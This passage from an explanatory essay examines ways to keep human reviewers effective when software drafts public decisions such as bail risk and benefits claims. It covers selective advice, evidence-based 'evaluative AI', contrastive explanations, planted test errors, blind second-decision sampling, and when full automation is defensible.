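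Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Dislike may be less of an obstacle than the paper's abstract suggests, at least in a 15-minute task.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Another option is to show advice less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,096 people estimated how likely each of 50 defendants was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. The cases were real, so the researchers knew what had happened.

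Participants first made their own estimate. One group then always saw a risk algorithm's estimate. Another group saw it only when a second model, trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions, predicted that the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. This group saw the algorithm's estimate for 37% of defendants.

Selective advice reduced the average error to 38 percentage points, compared with 42 with constant advice and 44 with none. It also changed the kind of mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as a high-risk rating. For 1,000 defendants like those in the data, their error rates work out as follows:

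| | Wrongly rated high-risk | Wrongly rated low-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant advice | 256 | 136 |
| Selective advice | 154 | 168 |

Selective advice therefore spares about 100 people a wrong high-risk rating but fails to flag about 30 more who go on to offend or miss court. If a wrong release is three times as bad as a wrong detention, as in the earlier example of the judge, the two systems cause almost the same harm (664 and 658 units).

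Constant advice also made people's first estimates, which they gave before seeing the advice, more like the algorithm's. For example, the algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice did so in 10.5% of their predictions, and these predictions were more accurate than their others. People with constant advice learned to almost never predict zero, while those with selective advice still did so 11% of the time. This is a problem for provisional judgements, because a referee who has seen hundreds of drafts may start to write the draft's conclusion before she opens it.

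People in the selective group seemed to learn more. Their first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62% of cases, compared with 58% for people who always saw advice and 52% for people who never saw any. But Noti and Chen found only a weak improvement when they compared these estimates with what the defendants did.

Giving advice selectively could make a mistaken recommendation more harmful, because people followed advice much more readily when it was rare. Reviewers might also take the absence of advice as a sign that they are right. The second model has to learn from cases with known outcomes, and a benefits office doesn't know the outcomes for most of the people it refuses.

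### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes that software should stop recommending decisions and instead give people the evidence for and against the options they are considering. He calls this *evaluative AI*. Most decision support is like a friend he names Bluster, who tells you what to do and defends that advice. Miller wants it to be more like another friend, Prudence, who asks what you are considering before giving you the evidence.

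In the warehouse worker's appeal, the referee would see the evidence that she quit, such as her missed shifts, beside the evidence that her employer dismissed her, such as the text message. Each item would link to its exhibit. Miller recommends this approach for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to consider, so it would suit a difficult appeal much better than routine renewals. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

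Experiments have given mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw the evidence on all three options made more accurate judgements and followed wrong advice less often than those who saw a recommendation with an explanation. However, the first group also ignored correct advice slightly more often.

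Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. His 375 participants estimated whether four people earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence for and against scored worst on average, and those who saw only a recommendation scored best, though the differences could be due to chance. The evidence group took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the recommendation group. Only 63% of the evidence group opened the evidence every time.

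Whether it is better to show people a recommendation or evidence on each option may depend on how accurate the AI is. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both with 140 people who sorted news items into categories, a task that people get right about 80% of the time alone. When the AI was 90% accurate, recommendations led to better final answers than evidence did. When it was 65% accurate, people who saw evidence made fewer mistakes on the items the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy was also higher, but not by enough to rule out chance.

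An agency could therefore have its software make recommendations in the kinds of case where it does better than staff, and present only evidence in the rest. But the software can leave out evidence, as Nevada's tool did in tests. If the software missed the text message, a list of evidence for both sides would look balanced but contain nothing that showed a dismissal.

### Explanations that teach

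In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned nothing from ordinary explanations that came with a recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, instead modeled the mistakes people usually make and explained why the AI's choice was better than the likely mistake.

The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the simulated AI recommended pilates. One explanation focused on flexibility, the difference between the two exercises. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates.

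| | Right answers with help | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right answers later, without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 58% | 47% |

People learned more from the contrastive explanations but were no better at catching errors. The small difference in accuracy with help could be due to chance. People who had to answer before they saw a contrastive explanation later scored 43%, which is not clearly different from the scores of the other two groups with AI, and they felt less competent. People who were more open to other points of view learned more from the contrastive explanations (52% against 42%).

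The final test came straight after the task, so the gain may not last. Still, the idea suits a benefits office that trains new staff. If new staff often treat missed shifts as a resignation, the draft could explain why this worker's missed shifts were not one. The office would need a record of the mistakes people make without the tool, and that record will go out of date once everyone uses the tool.

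Most of these experiments used simulated AI or simple statistical models, although GPT-4 wrote the explanations about exercises. Newer language models would make fewer mistakes and write more convincing text. That could make it harder to keep reviewers thinking, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it does.

### Reasons, workloads and authority

Changes to the job itself have much less evidence behind them. One proposal is to make reviewers give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it. The Home Office's IPIC tool requires reasons only for rejections, so accepting is less work. Requiring them for both would remove that incentive to accept and leave a record of the reasons for either decision. If each explanation took two minutes, a reviewer who accepted 30 recommendations in a day would spend an extra hour on them.

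Reviewers can satisfy such a rule with a stock paragraph, as Canadian visa officers could, or have a chatbot write the reasons. A more demanding form would ask for the strongest fact against the decision and the page on which it appears. The referee could hardly complete it without opening the exhibits. (She could still copy the fact from the draft if the draft mentions it.)

Caseload limits would address the lack of time that Polish clerks complained about. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, someone who works seven and a half hours can complete 30 in a day. With a target of 100, she has four and a half minutes for each. An agency should measure how long a review takes when the reviewer reads the file, and base the limit on that. The limit will lengthen the queue unless the agency hires more people, and late decisions also harm claimants.

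Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without fearing for their careers. The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's paper followed advice she thought was wrong, because a failed override would count against her. A manager could remove this incentive by treating a wrong approval as seriously as a wrong override. But most of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study made decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm. An agency that protects overrides without telling reviewers which ones were right may get more bad overrides.

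### Planting errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. A benefits office could similarly mix deliberately wrong drafts in with the real ones. If it plants 50 over a year and reviewers catch 30, it knows that they catch about 60% of errors of that kind.

Planted errors can also make checking worthwhile. In the effort calculation, the reviewer stopped inspecting when the system's error rate fell to 2%, because inspection was worth the effort only above about 2.2%. If the office adds ten wrong drafts to every 1,000 real ones, the error rate she faces rises to about 3%. She will start inspecting again, provided missing a planted error matters to her as much as missing a real one.

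The office should build these drafts from old cases with settled answers and make sure that no planted ruling ever reaches a claimant. It should also include some old cases in which the draft is right, to see whether reviewers have started rejecting everything that looks suspicious. Choosing realistic errors is the hard part, because a plausible misreading of the rules is harder to invent than a wrong date. Wrong dates are also easy to find, so a high detection rate may only show that the planted errors were obvious.

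### What a 5% blind sample can reveal

In a blind second decision, another caseworker decides the same claim from the original file without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Suppose a benefits office uses a tool to help decide whether to grant or refuse 20,000 claims a year. It picks 5% of them at random, or 1,000 claims, for a second decision. A senior panel settles every case in which the tool, the reviewer and the second caseworker don't all agree, without knowing who reached which conclusion.

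The results might look like this:

| | Reviewer approved | Reviewer overrode | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation right | 920 | 10 | 930 |
| Recommendation wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The office already knew that its reviewers override 5% of recommendations. It now also knows that the tool is wrong in about 7% of cases, and that reviewers catch 40 of the 70 errors but override 10 correct recommendations. The 30 missed errors and 10 mistaken overrides leave 40 wrong final decisions, or 4%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between 3% and 5.4%, so the office makes between 600 and 1,100 wrong decisions a year.

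The office can also work out what review achieves. Review lowers the error rate from 7% to 4%, which prevents about 600 wrong decisions a year. If each review takes 15 minutes, the office spends 5,000 hours a year on review, or a little over eight hours for each wrong decision prevented. It can use these figures to judge whether review is worth the time, which also depends on how much harm a wrong decision does.

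If the second decision takes an hour per case, the sample takes 1,000 hours, just over half of a full-time job, plus the panel's time. Unlike appeals, the sample includes claimants who were wrongly refused and never complained.

The 4% is a minimum, because the panel never sees a case in which everyone made the same mistake. It could also examine some of the unanimous cases. A random sample contains few unusual cases. If they make up a tenth of all claims, the sample has about 100 of them, and 11 errors among those would mean a true rate between about 6% and 19%. The office should therefore sample unusual claims more heavily and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate. Some disagreements will have no right answer, as with the supervisor's angry text message. The panel should record these separately, because they show where the guidance is unclear.

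If the office shares the blind decisions among its staff, each caseworker decides about one claim in 20 without the tool. This gives her regular practice and shows whether she can still do the work. Nobody has yet tested how much practice caseworkers need. Noti and Chen's results suggest that people who use the tool every day may start to share its mistakes, so the office should give some of the blind decisions to staff who rarely use it.

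### Automating fully and investing in appeals

The office could also stop reviewing recommendations and use the 5,000 hours for appeals and audits. This would answer Green's objection that a promise of human oversight makes flawed tools easier to adopt. But in the example, wrong decisions would rise from about 800 to 1,400 a year before any corrections, so the appeals and audits would have to correct at least 600 of them to prevent an increase.

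Relying on claimants to find the errors probably wouldn't work, since many never appeal. Audits would have to find many of these errors without a complaint.

A compromise is to automate only the grants. If the tool recommends 14,000 grants and 6,000 refusals, the same 5,000 hours allow 50 minutes for each recommended refusal instead of 15 minutes for every claim. A caseworker could then decide these claims from the file. She would soon realise that the tool had recommended refusing every claim she saw, so the office should mix in some that it recommended granting. The office would also pay some people who don't qualify. If it later demands the money back from people who made no mistake, as the Dutch tax authority did from many parents, the compromise only delays the harm.

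Full automation is defensible when the rule leaves no room for judgement, the facts come from reliable records, and mistakes are easy to notice and quick to reverse. Raising everyone's pension by the same percentage each year is an example. The law must also permit automation, and a blind sample should show a low error rate, including among unusual cases.

It is not defensible for removing a child from home, rejecting an asylum claim or accusing someone of fraud. Those decisions depend on judgement or disputed facts, and a successful appeal may come too late to undo the harm. Michigan's false fraud accusations show how serious that harm can be. The same applies to most refusals of basic benefits, because a family can lose its home while waiting for a hearing.

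Even where automation is defensible, someone has to hear the appeals without starting from the software's draft. The office therefore still has to train and employ people who can decide claims on their own, and those people will get less practice once the software handles all the routine claims.
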